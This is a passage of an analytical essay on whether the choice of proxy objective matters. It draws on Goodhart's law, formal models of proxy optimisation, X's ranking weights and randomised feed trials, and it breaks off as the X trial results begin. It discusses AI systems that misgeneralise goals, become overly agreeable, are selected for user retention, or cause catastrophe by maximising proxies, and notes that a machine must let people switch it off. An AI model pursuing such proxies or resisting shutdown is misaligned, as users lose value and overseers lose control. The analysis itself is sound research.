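# Does optimising a proxy such as engagement or compliance make the choice of objective function irrelevant?

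## What the question means and what evidence could answer it

Many automated systems choose, rank or write things by maximising a number. The number is a proxy for something the designers care about but cannot compute, such as whether a reader found the news worth the time or whether a chatbot's answer solved the problem. Economists and machine-learning researchers have long observed that optimising a proxy heavily tends to make it a worse measure of the goal. Some conclude more broadly that it hardly matters which number a system maximises.

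The *goal* is what designers or users want from a system, whether or not anyone can measure it. The *objective function* is the quantity the system is built or trained to maximise. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity optimised in place of the goal. *Engagement* means recorded use of a product, such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. *Compliance* means doing what a user, an instruction or a grader asks, as far as this is recorded. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the proxy is optimised, for example how many candidates a search compares or how long training runs.

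### A feed and a chatbot

The social network X ranks posts by predicted engagement. In notes to the code it released in May, X (2026) describes a model that estimates, for each user and post, the probability of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, sharing, blocking the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and sorts posts by the total. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. X published the weights in August, and copying a link to a post then counted forty times as much as liking it, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026).

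X keeps changing these numbers. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a like was worth 0.708 points in early December 2026 and a predicted "not interested" was worth −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. This is a weaker source because it is one user's reading of successive releases. A revision of this size can change which of two posts scores higher. Suppose one post has a 30% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a "not interested", and another has chances of 20% and 0.05%. Counting only these two actions, and keeping the like at 0.708, the posts score 0.126 and 0.120 with the August penalty. With the December penalty they score 0.101 and 0.114, so the second post moves ahead.

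*Why Do AI Systems Misbehave?*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how a chatbot gets its objective in stages. Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection, then train it further towards answers that people prefer. The later stage often uses *reinforcement learning*, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score, called the *reward*. The score may come from a second model trained on human judgements, or from a grader that measures compliance by checking whether the answer followed instructions.

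OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes the goal as the user leaving the product "having done what you came for", and plays down time spent and clicks. But the company also tracks another engagement proxy, whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes returning as a sign of usefulness.

A system can also be optimised for an objective that nobody wrote down. Companies often choose between two versions of a product with an A/B test, giving each version to a random group of users and keeping the one with the better figures. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that if those figures include how many users stay, repeated tests select for retention, whatever the training reward was. A full account of what a chatbot optimises therefore has to include how its maker chooses updates.

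### Choosing the proxy is choosing the objective

When a system optimises engagement instead of its intended goal, engagement is its objective function. It is therefore illogical to claim that the objective function makes no difference because the system optimises engagement, though this is only one version of the irrelevance claim.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) give a simple model of proxy optimisation in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. A regulator, meaning anyone who steers a system by a measure, chooses which states of the system to permit. Each state *s* has a goal value *G(s)*, which the regulator cannot use directly, and a proxy value *M(s)*, which the regulator can. The regulator sets a threshold *c* and permits only states where *M(s)* ≥ *c*. Because this rule does not include *G*, two regulators with opposite goals who pick the same proxy and threshold will permit the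 same states. The goal can therefore affect the result only through the choice of *M*.

Real designers can also filter the output, stop training early or withdraw a bad update, as OpenAI did in 2025 when one made its model too agreeable. Each step also depends on something people noticed or measured, so the same point applies.

The argument shows that only the proxy influences the outcome, but it leaves open whether two different proxies would produce different outcomes. Some would not. For example, doubling every weight in X's formula leaves the posts in the same order. It is an empirical question whether likes and users' own ratings of posts would select much the same feed.

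### Four claims of irrelevance

People who say the choice of objective hardly matters may mean any of four things, and each implies a different result when someone changes the objective.

1. *Every proxy fails under enough optimisation.* A new objective changes how soon the goal suffers, or in what way, but under continued pressure the goal suffers regardless.
2. *Most sensible proxies track the goal.* Exchanging one sensible proxy for another leaves the goal about equally well served.
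3. *Trained systems do not pursue their training objective.* In the strong form, behaviour stays much the same when the training objective changes.
4. *Users, data and surroundings decide the outcome.* A new objective with the same users and data changes little, while new users or data under the old objective change a lot.

The first two cannot both be true at the same level of optimisation pressure, because the goal is poorly served under one and well served under the other. Both start from an old observation about measures and targets.

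### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once the authorities use it to steer the economy. The best-known version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens.

- **Regressional.** Selecting for a high proxy also selects for error in the proxy. The winner of an auction is likely to be a bidder who overestimated what the item was worth.
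- **Extremal.** Optimisation moves the system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge that reads too low in storms will mislead anyone who uses it to predict storm damage.
- **Causal.** The regulator's own action breaks the link. A teacher who alters the grades raises the measure of learning and teaches nobody anything.
- **Adversarial.** Other people with aims of their own exploit the measure. In a story from colonial India, which may not be true, the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

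The regressional effect is the only one that no design can avoid, because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its error. It is also the mildest. In the simplest model, where the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, picking candidates with high proxy scores yields less of the goal than the scores suggest but still more than picking at random. So "every proxy fails" is true if it means that results fall short of what the proxy suggests, but the claim that optimising a proxy causes harm needs further support.

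In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the outcome of optimising a proxy depends on how often very large gaps between proxy and goal occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it does damage. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI because human preferences have many dimensions, a proxy leaves many of them unconstrained, and the gap can grow along any of those. Nobody can say in advance where the damage begins, so they want to limit optimisation itself. Their argument is serious, but the theorems behind it cover particular families of probability distributions, and extending them to all general-purpose systems is a judgement. The gap also differs between proxies, so the choice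 would be irrelevant only if every available proxy were bad in the same way.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. It also proves that an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities improves on the status quo if the proxy carries any information at all about that objective. Working systems fall somewhere between these extremes, where the theorems allow one proxy to be beneficial and another harmful at the same level of capability.

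### Training and surroundings

The third claim rests on a good argument that is easy to overextend. According to *Reward is not the optimization target*, reward strengthens whatever internal routines were active when it arrived, rather than becoming the thing the system values. Rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish, for example, builds up routines for recognising rubbish, approaching it and putting it away. Maier and colleagues reach a related conclusion from statistics. A trained model falls short of its objective for at least one of three reasons, and in practice for all three: the model class cannot represent the best solution, the training data are only a sample, and the training procedure stops before it finds the optimum.

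Neither argument implies that the choice of reward is irrelevant. If reward strengthens the routines that earned it, different rewards will generally strengthen different routines. And training on two different rewards can produce different models even if neither model reaches the optimum for its reward.

The strong form holds in one situation, when two objectives give the same score to everything that happens in training. Training then can't distinguish between them, even if their definitions differ. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes an agent that trained in a video game and learned to go right when its designers wanted it to get the coin. Both aims fitted the training equally well, and the difference appeared only when conditions changed. If the designers had rewarded going right from the start, they could have ended up with the same agent.

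*Users, data and surroundings* includes several possible causes of a model's behaviour. *The it in AI models is the dataset* (2023) argues that the dataset determines behaviour and "nothing else" does, because image generators of very different design converge on the same output after long training on the same pictures. But all those generators were trained to reproduce their dataset, so they would be expected to agree. Their agreement doesn't show what happens when a second stage of training rewards some outputs over others. CSET lists the training goal as one cause among several, alongside data, architecture, the surrounding software and the conversation so far. Its example for software is the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek R1, which refused to criticise the ruling party, though the refusals disappeared when people ran the bare model themselves. Cases like this show that other things matter,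 but the objective could still matter a great deal.

### The swap experiment

The direct test is to change the objective, hold everything else fixed, and measure an outcome that neither objective contains. For a feed, this means randomly assigning users to one of two rankings of the same pool of posts, as researchers did on X, and later asking both groups about, for example, their political views. For a language model, it means training two copies of one model on different rewards, with the same prompts and training time, and testing both on a third measure.

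The outcome used to compare two objectives has to lie outside both. A feed ranked for clicks should win on clicks, but that doesn't show whether it serves the goal better. Holding everything else fixed is also hard. Two rewards may have different scales, or one may be easier to raise, so equal training time does not mean equal optimisation pressure. On a social network, authors also adapt to the ranking. Mick reports that X now labels posts written to attract replies and may remove the ranking points they get for replies; such posts exist because the ranking rewarded them. An experiment that changes the feed of a few thousand readers leaves authors' incentives unchanged, so it misses any part of the effect that comes from changes in what people write.

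A proxy that correlates with the goal among ordinary candidates can still mislead when it is optimised, because optimisation picks unusual ones. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives an example. Five actions are each worth $10, and the estimates of their value are off by about $2 either way. Five others each lose $20, with estimates off by about $100. Every estimate is right on average, but choosing the action with the highest estimate means choosing a losing one about nine times in ten, because the largest overestimates are all in that group. Adding more actions of both kinds makes a losing choice more likely.

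Correlation can also mislead in the other direction. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied a proxy *M* that equals the goal *G* plus a gap, where goal and gap both follow a bell curve. When the two are independent and the goal has three times the gap's variance, the goal averages about 0.75*m* among candidates whose proxy exceeds a high threshold *m*, so it keeps rising as the threshold rises. Over the same candidates, the correlation between proxy and goal falls towards zero, roughly as 3.5/*m*. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. Someone who watched only the correlation would wrongly conclude that the proxy had stopped working. Testing a proxy therefore requires measuring the goal itself, or using the best independent measure of it, at the optimisation pressure the system will actually apply.

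### When an experiment finds no difference

Finding no change after swapping one objective function for another is sometimes good evidence that the choice is irrelevant, but it can also result from a weak experiment, most often one with too few people. By a standard rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting an effect requires about 16/*d*² people in each group, where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.05 therefore needs some 6,400 people per group. An experiment with 400 per group would miss it about nine times in ten, yet across hundreds of millions of users an effect of that size could still be worth having or avoiding. A null result is therefore useful mainly for the range of effects it rules out.

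A feed may affect people slowly, through their habits and the accounts they come to follow, so a trial of a few weeks captures only the early effects. Maier and colleagues point out that a recommender changes the users whose behaviour supplies its later data. Earlier effects also outlast a change of ranking, because someone who has spent years on an engagement-ranked feed still follows the same accounts after switching to a chronological one. Turning a ranking off therefore does not simply reverse the effects of turning it on, and a fair test includes both. Language models have a similar problem, because developers often constrain each stage of training to keep the model close to where the previous stage left it. That constraint alone may keep a new reward in the last stage from changing much.

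Finally, the experimenter may measure the wrong outcome. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a network of 500 users, each played by a language model with a persona drawn from American election surveys, and replaced engagement ranking with newest-first order. Users clustered with their own party as much as before, so on that outcome the objective looks irrelevant. But attention became far more equal. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for complete concentration, fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. The link between partisan extremity and influence, however, grew stronger. Whether the change seems to do nothing, help or harm therefore depends on which outcome is measured. Simulated users are only a rough guide to real ones, and the change affected only half of each ten-post timeline, because the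 other five posts came from followed accounts in every condition.

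## When maximising a proxy helps and when it harms in a model with two values

In a formal model the goal is a formula, so we can change the objective and calculate the effect on the goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proposes such a model, which later papers criticise and extend. The model describes a state of the world by a list of features that people value. More of any feature is better if the others stay the same, but every feature uses resources, and a state is feasible only if total resource use stays within a fixed limit. Each feature has a minimum level. A designer gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of the features. The machine then changes the world step by step, within the limit, to maximise the proxy.

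Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a feed with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The feed's value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The feed starts in chronological or random order, with high diversity and well-being. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. As the machine optimises the proxy, the feed's value rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it began. They found the same pattern with every other pair of features in the proxy.

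Every pair of features ends at the same value because the example treats all four features alike, so this result doesn't support the claim that every proxy fails. The final value does depend on how many features the proxy includes. If no feature can fall below zero, maximising a single feature leads to a feed worth 10, the sum of two to 14.1, the sum of three to 17.3, and the sum of all four to 20, the best possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't give these figures, which follow from the formula for the limit.

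### Why omitted features fall to their floor

The model's basic theorem is that when the proxy can rise no further, every feature it omits is at its floor, however the proxy weighs the features it includes. If an omitted feature were still above its floor, the machine could lower it a little without changing the proxy and use the freed resources to increase an included feature. The proxy would then rise, which is impossible if it is already at its maximum.

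The theorem doesn't show that this outcome is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it "may not even be suboptimal", and Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a case where it is ideal. Two features *x* and *y* may add up to at most 5, and value is *x* + 2*y*. A unit of *y* adds twice as much value as a unit of *x* and counts the same towards the limit, so the best state has *x* at zero. A machine that maximises *y* alone therefore reaches the best possible state.

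The proof also assumes that the machine can lower any one feature without changing the others. In practice, features often depend on each other. A bakery that maximises sales may be unable to use worse flour without losing customers, and then maximising sales protects the quality of the bread. The theorem applies to features that can be lowered without lowering the proxy. Whether a feed that maximises clicks can become less accurate without losing clicks, for example, depends on its readers and can't be determined from the model.

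Many real proxies are not part of the goal. Clicks have little value in themselves, but designers use them because they tend to accompany things that have value. Neth shows that the theorem covers this case too, because the proof does not depend on people valuing what the proxy measures. Suppose that only *x* has value and *y* is the proxy, chosen because the two have usually risen together. If *x* and *y* compete for the same resources, fully optimising *y* still drives *x* to its minimum. The theorem gives one explanation of why correlations break down under optimisation pressure.

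### Neth's example, step by step

Neth's main example has two features, which could be happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). Value is *x* + *y*. Neither feature can be negative, and feasible states must stay within the limit 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, so each further unit of a feature uses up twice as much of the limit as the one before. The best feasible state has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32 and has a value of about 6.64.

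Now suppose beauty is hard to measure and the machine maximises *x* alone. The world ends up near (4.25, 0), which is worth 4.25. Whether this is a loss depends on where the world started. It is a loss of 1.75 if the world started at (3, 3), which is worth 6, but a gain of 0.25 if it started at (2, 2), which is worth 4.

The path matters as well. If the machine leaves *y* alone until it runs out of spare resources, then from (3, 3) it can raise *x* to 3.58, which brings value to 6.58, close to the best possible. After that it can raise *x* only by cutting *y*. By (4, 2), value is back at 6. Raising *x* by the last quarter of a unit then requires cutting *y* by two units, because increasing *x* now takes so many resources and cutting *y* frees so few. From (2, 2), the machine reaches (4, 2) before it has to cut anything, so value rises from 4 to 6 and then drops to 4.25. Full optimisation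 can therefore leave people better off than before and still destroy most of the value gained on the way.

The formulas above are also enough for a clean swap experiment, which Neth does not carry out. Suppose the machine maximises *x* + *wy*, where *w* is the weight the proxy gives to *y*. This proxy is highest when 2^*y* equals *w* times 2^*x*, provided that *y* is above its floor. Together with the limit, this gives 2^*x* = 20/(1 + *w*) and 2^*y* = 20*w*/(1 + *w*).

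| Weight on *y* | End state | Value | Change from (3, 3) | Change from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | −1.75 | +0.25 |
| 0.1 | (4.18, 0.86) | 5.05 | −0.95 | +1.05 |
| 0.25 | (4, 2) | 6.00 | 0 | +2.00 |
| 0.5 | (3.74, 2.74) | 6.47 | +0.47 | +2.47 |
| 1 (the goal itself) | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 | +0.64 | +2.64 |

A proxy that counts *y* at half its true weight badly misdescribes what people want, yet unlimited optimisation of it ends within 0.17 of the best possible value. If the world starts at (3, 3), people end up better off when the proxy's weight on *y* is between a quarter and four, and worse off when it is outside that range. A proxy that gives *y* a weight below 1/19 does no better than one that omits *y*, because the machine still pushes *y* to its floor.

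The choice matters even more if the omitted feature can fall further. Suppose *y* could drop to −10. Maximising *x* alone would then end near (4.32, −10), which is worth −5.68, and the further drop in *y* would raise *x* by only 0.07. Maximising *x* + 0.5*y* would still end at (3.74, 2.74), because that proxy never pushes *y* near its lower limit.

### When does full optimisation leave people worse off?

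Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a general condition under which every proxy that omits something does harm. They give a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. It concerns the set of all states that are worth at least a given amount and stay within the resource limit, ignoring the floors. This set must be closed and bounded, whatever the amount. Roughly, someone who keeps changing the world in any one direction must eventually exceed the resource limit or reach a state worth less than that amount.

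If Compactness holds, fully optimising an incomplete proxy can push value below any given level, provided that some omitted feature has a low enough minimum. The proof is similar to the earlier one. Among the feasible states worth at least, say, 3, one has the highest proxy score. From there, the machine can lower an omitted feature and use the freed resources to raise the proxy further. The proxy's overall maximum must therefore be at a state worth less than 3. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved the converse, that without Compactness the guarantee fails for some proxy.

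Neth objects that Compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem depends on the floors. The two-value example satisfies Compactness, but a machine that starts at (2, 2) and maximises *x* leaves people better off, because *y* cannot fall below zero. It is too strong because it rules out any measure of value that has a lowest possible level. If nothing can be worse than −100, then every feasible state is worth at least −100, and the set of these states is unbounded below. But limiting how bad things can get does not make a proxy safe. Neth rescales value in the example to lie between 0 and 1, without changing how the states rank. Compactness then fails, and the machine still ends in the same corner.

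Neth proposes two replacements.

- **Minimal Balance.** In every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance.** At least one omitted feature is above its floor today, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its floor is worse than today.

Full optimisation pushes every omitted feature to its minimum, so it misses the best state if Minimal Balance holds and ends in a state worse than the present one if Actual Balance holds. In the two-value example, Minimal Balance holds because the best state has *y* at 3.32. Actual Balance holds if the present state is (3, 3), which is worth more than any state without *y* (at most 4.25), but fails if it is (2, 2). Both conditions also assume less about value than Compactness, which needs a numerical scale. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states from better to worse,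 and Minimal Balance needs only a way to identify the best states.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it says that the state the machine is moving towards is worse than the current one. It is still useful because it turns a general worry into a question we can investigate for a particular proxy. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The condition holds if papers of the least possible significance, however many the department published, would be worse than its current research. Neth finds this plausible for many proxies because the world is already at least somewhat well-rounded. That is a reasonable default for a working institution, but it is less convincing where the feature the proxy omits is already near its minimum, as in a school that teaches very little of anything and starts to maximise reading scores.

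Neth measures the damage in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the value of the best feasible state minus the value of the state the proxy leads to. *Actual proxy loss* is the value of the present state minus the value of the state the proxy leads to. For the proxy *x*, the ideal loss is about 2.4, and the actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). The ideal loss is also the most value worth giving up to learn the true goal and maximise that instead. Replacing *x* with *x* + 0.5*y* cuts the ideal loss from about 2.4 to 0.17, so in this example a rough idea of how much beauty matters gives over nine tenths of the benefit of perfect knowledge.

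*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) gives a more general bound, which holds for any set of options, any goal and any proxy. The ideal loss is small if the proxy does not greatly overrate any option and there is at least one good option that it does not greatly underrate. The second condition is much easier to meet, since one good option is enough. So if two proxies are equally accurate on average, the better one is usually the one whose worst overestimate is smaller.

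### Proxies that include everything

The theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply only to proxies that leave something out, and Neth points out that proxies can be wrong in other ways. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that include every valued feature but trade them off at the wrong rates. Maximising such a proxy always leads to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where no feature can rise unless another falls. But the wrong trade-offs can lead to any point on it, including the worst. In Neth's example, the worst points of the frontier are the two corners, worth 4.25 each, and a weight below 1/19 leads to one of them. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant run by a machine whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With some weightings, the machine serves as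 many meals as possible and satisfies nobody.

They also asked how accurate a proxy must be to rule out the worst outcome. In one of their examples, a machine controls two railway switches, which allow four arrangements. The proxy scores three of them exactly as people do but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide, so a machine that fully optimises the proxy causes the crash. The same construction works in a continuous world for any standard of accuracy short of perfection, because the proxy can match the goal almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst state.

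These theorems are about what can exist. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the spiked proxy is not natural, that they have not shown how likely training is to produce anything like it, and that most natural proxies meeting a strict standard should serve people well. Their results rule out a guarantee based on average accuracy, but they don't show that comparing two proxies is pointless. The result for proxies that include every feature implies that the comparison is useful, since the weights alone determine where on the frontier the machine stops.

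Statistical models of Goodhart's law, which have no resource limit, give similar results. Majka and El-Mhamdi examined a proxy whose large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, much as *x* is highest in Neth's example where *y* is lowest. As the selection threshold rises, the average goal falls towards zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when extreme errors are rarer. Doubling the threshold cuts the average goal to a quarter in one version of the model, and to an eighth in a version with rarer extreme errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had found the opposite for errors unrelated to the goal. Maier and colleagues, summarising this research, note that optimisation remains useful if extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error. Designers can influence which kind of error they get when they choose the proxy.

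### Changing the proxy or stopping early

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommended that designers revise proxies rather than abandon them. They define a feature's *sensitivity* as the value that a little more of it adds, divided by the resources needed to produce it. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, the same resources produce four times as much *y* as *x*, so *y* has four times the sensitivity. A machine that has been maximising *x* should switch to *y* at that point, if not before.

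A proxy made of the most sensitive features provably improves value as long as the world stays close to the state for which the designer chose the proxy and the machine doesn't waste resources. If the designer keeps updating the proxy, and the machine changes only the most and the least sensitive feature at each step, the process ends at the best feasible state. This assumes compactness and some smoothness of the value and cost functions. The assumption about waste matters because a machine that may throw away any amount of a feature the proxy omits, for a tiny gain in the proxy, can do harm in the first instant. The only safe policy is then to switch it off at once.

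Neth thinks the recipe is too demanding, because a designer must be able to measure every feature and know how much each one adds to value in every state. People use proxies because they cannot do these things. In the two-value example, for instance, the most and least sensitive features are the only features, so following the recipe amounts to maximising *x* + *y*. Holding the other features constant is also hard if nobody can measure them. Neth accepts the broader lesson that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent the harm, and says that using several proxies at once can also help, unless they all omit the same thing.

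A less demanding strategy, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to maximise the best available proxy, stop as soon as things get worse, and look for a better one. People need to know only whether true value is rising or falling. In the example, someone who stopped the machine at the right moment on the way from (3, 3) would have 6.58 instead of 4.25. Developers of language models do something similar when they end training early.

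Neth considers this remedy plausible but not secure, because the harm may appear only after a delay, or value may fall for an unrelated reason while maximising the proxy is still helping. The machine also has to let people switch it off. A further difficulty is that the proxy doesn't show when value starts to fall. On the way from (3, 3), *x* rises by 0.58 while value improves and by another 0.67 while value declines. To detect the turning point, someone has to watch *y*, or at least something that moves with it.

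### The argument from capable agents

In all these models a good enough proxy, or a well-timed stop, prevents the harm. The strongest argument that this won't last is the theorem about highly capable agents in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy. They consider an agent that knows how its environment works and maximises a fixed score for outcomes. An outcome here is a whole future history of what the agent observes. They call the result a catastrophe if the expected true value falls below a chosen safety threshold. They prove that, under certain conditions, avoiding a catastrophe requires

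*I* ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*.

*I* is how many bits of information the proxy carries about the true scores. Each outcome has an average chance, across the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring it about if it tried, and *p* is the highest of these averages. *D* measures how far below the safety threshold the value is expected to be when a capable agent pursues an objective that contains no information about what people want, with an allowance for how much that value varies.

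The reasoning behind the formula is that an objective must rank many futures correctly, because any one good future may turn out to be unreachable. *D* corresponds roughly to the information needed to identify a good outcome, and 1/*p* to the number of alternatives the objective must rank. For an agent that writes software, Marklund and his co-authors suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the objective might need to rank millions or billions of outcomes. That is more information than any designer could supply. They accept that designers can patch any particular failure once they have seen it, but think there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance.

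Their second theorem, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*, concerns an agent with limited capabilities. The agent starts from the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing specific about the environment, and is penalised for moving away from them. However small a limit is set on the information a proxy carries, there is a proxy within that limit and a level of optimisation pressure at which this agent does better than the starting policies. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may really be better than others. A proxy that would be disastrous for a very capable agent to optimise can therefore be useful to a weaker one. As in Neth's example, optimising the proxy helps at first and does harm later.

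The strength of the first theorem's result depends on inputs that nobody has measured. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an uninformative objective would yield about 0.000001. *D* is then about 9 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance, the proxy needs 9 billion bits, or about a gigabyte. If the chance is one in ten, it needs 90 bits, less than a short sentence. The estimate in terabytes assumes that good outcomes are extremely rare among all possible outcomes.

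The theorem also assumes that the true scores of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one future is good gives no information about another that differs from it by a single keystroke. Marklund and his co-authors recognise that this is unrealistic and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups and all members of a group have the same score. They argue that this hardly helps, because a group should be about as hard to attain as its members. That may be true of groups of nearly identical histories, but it is doubtful for broad groups, such as all the futures in which the agent finishes a small task and changes little else. A capable agent could nearly always reach one of those, so 1/*p* would be close to 1.

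The theorem depends most on the assumption that whether an outcome is good is independent of whether it is attainable. In ordinary life the two are connected. Leaving things roughly as they are is usually both possible and tolerable, so an objective that strongly favours small changes could be safe without containing much detail. Such an objective would give up some of the benefit of a capable agent, and "small change" is hard to define, but the theorem does not rule out a safe objective of this kind.

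The proof has two further limits, both given in the paper. The objective is fixed before the agent learns about its environment, so the proof does not cover agents that keep asking people what they want and revise the objective accordingly. It also does not directly cover most current systems, which developers train and then release with frozen parameters. These systems do not explicitly maximise a score once in use, though they may behave as if they did.

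If all the assumptions do hold, the theorem supports the claim that every proxy fails, but only for agents above some unspecified level of capability. Proxies can still differ above that level, since one that falls just short of the safety threshold is better than one that ends at the worst possible outcome.

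## Turning engagement ranking off and on at Facebook, Instagram and X

Nobody can write down the goal of a social media feed as a formula, so researchers judge a ranking by what happens to the people who use it. They often compare it with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. Chronological order is an objective too, since it favours recent posts and accounts that post often, but it ignores predicted engagement. In a large trial on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, researchers switched engagement ranking off for a random group of users. In a trial on X in 2023, they switched it off for some users and on for others, and the two changes had different results.

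### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

In 2020 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics to study how the two platforms affected that year's US election. Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, led the study's trial of chronological feeds, which included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). American adults saw an invitation at the top of their feeds in August, and those who accepted answered surveys and shared data on their activity. From 24 September to 23 December, a random group had a chronological feed while the rest kept the default ranking.

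Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the lead academics had the final say over what they published. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to assess its independence, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

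The chronological feed made people use the platforms less. Participants with the default ranking spent 73% more time a day than the average monthly user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The chronological group therefore spent about 21% less time than the default group, the same figure Eckles gives for Facebook in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (2023). Some of that time went to competitors. Iyer reports that people with the chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

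Switching to newest-first order also changed what people saw, partly for the worse. On Facebook, content from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%, from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%, and political content rose by 15%. Uncivil posts fell by 43%, and people saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The changes on Instagram were smaller, with untrustworthy content rising by 22% and no fall in incivility. Facebook's default ranking therefore showed people less untrustworthy content but more uncivil content than newest-first order did.

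Guess's team had predicted that the chronological feed would reduce *affective polarisation* (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other) and *issue polarisation* (how far apart the parties' supporters are on policy). They found no significant change in either, in other key attitudes or in turnout. Eckles, who worked for Facebook until 2017, points out the small exception that news knowledge fell by 0.035 standard deviations among the participants, before the researchers weighted the results to represent American users.

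The trial could detect an effect on affective polarisation as small as about 0.03 standard deviations. That is small by the usual conventions, but affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or slightly under 0.03 a year. The result therefore rules out a large effect within the three months, but not one about as big as a typical year's growth.

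### The emergency changes to Facebook's ranking

Facebook's default ranking changed during the trial. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud and other harmful content. The full list is not public, but a leaked memo from the congressional investigation of the January 6 attack describes twelve of them, according to Tech Policy Press. Some reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's software, that it contained hate speech or incitement to violence.

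In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Guess's team had not reported these measures, which changed the control group's feed. Using other Meta data on views of more than a thousand news sources, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% between early November 2020 and early March 2021. They concluded that readers of the study might wrongly credit Facebook's ordinary ranking with limiting misinformation.

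Guess's team replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking in use at the time, and that readers should not apply the result to other rankings. They stood by their conclusions and said the original article had acknowledged that a different ranking might have given different results. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Wagner said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been open about the changes.

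In the trial, the share of untrustworthy content was 41% lower with the default ranking than with the chronological feed. If the emergency measures caused the entire 24% drop, applied throughout the trial and did not affect the chronological feed, a rough calculation suggests that the share would still have been about 22% lower without them. This probably overstates the correction, because the measures began part-way through the trial, though the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and an election-time surge in misinformation could have hidden part of the drop. The share would probably still have been lower with the default ranking, but it is uncertain by how much.

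When Meta changed what its ranking penalised, untrustworthy news fell by about a quarter as a share of news views. This was a before-and-after comparison on one platform during an unusual election, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. But it suggests that a company can change the mix of news people see by adjusting its ranking objective, without giving up engagement ranking altogether.

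### Switching in both directions on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial conducted without X's cooperation. In 2023 users could choose between "For you", an algorithmic feed, and "Following", a chronological feed with posts only from accounts they followed. The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers recorded which feed each person already used, randomly assigned everyone to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 3,759 had started on the algorithmic feed and 1,206 on the chronological one.

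Each person who changed feed can therefore be properly compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. The percentages below come from the final survey, except those in the last row, which come from the accounts of participants who shared their X usernames.

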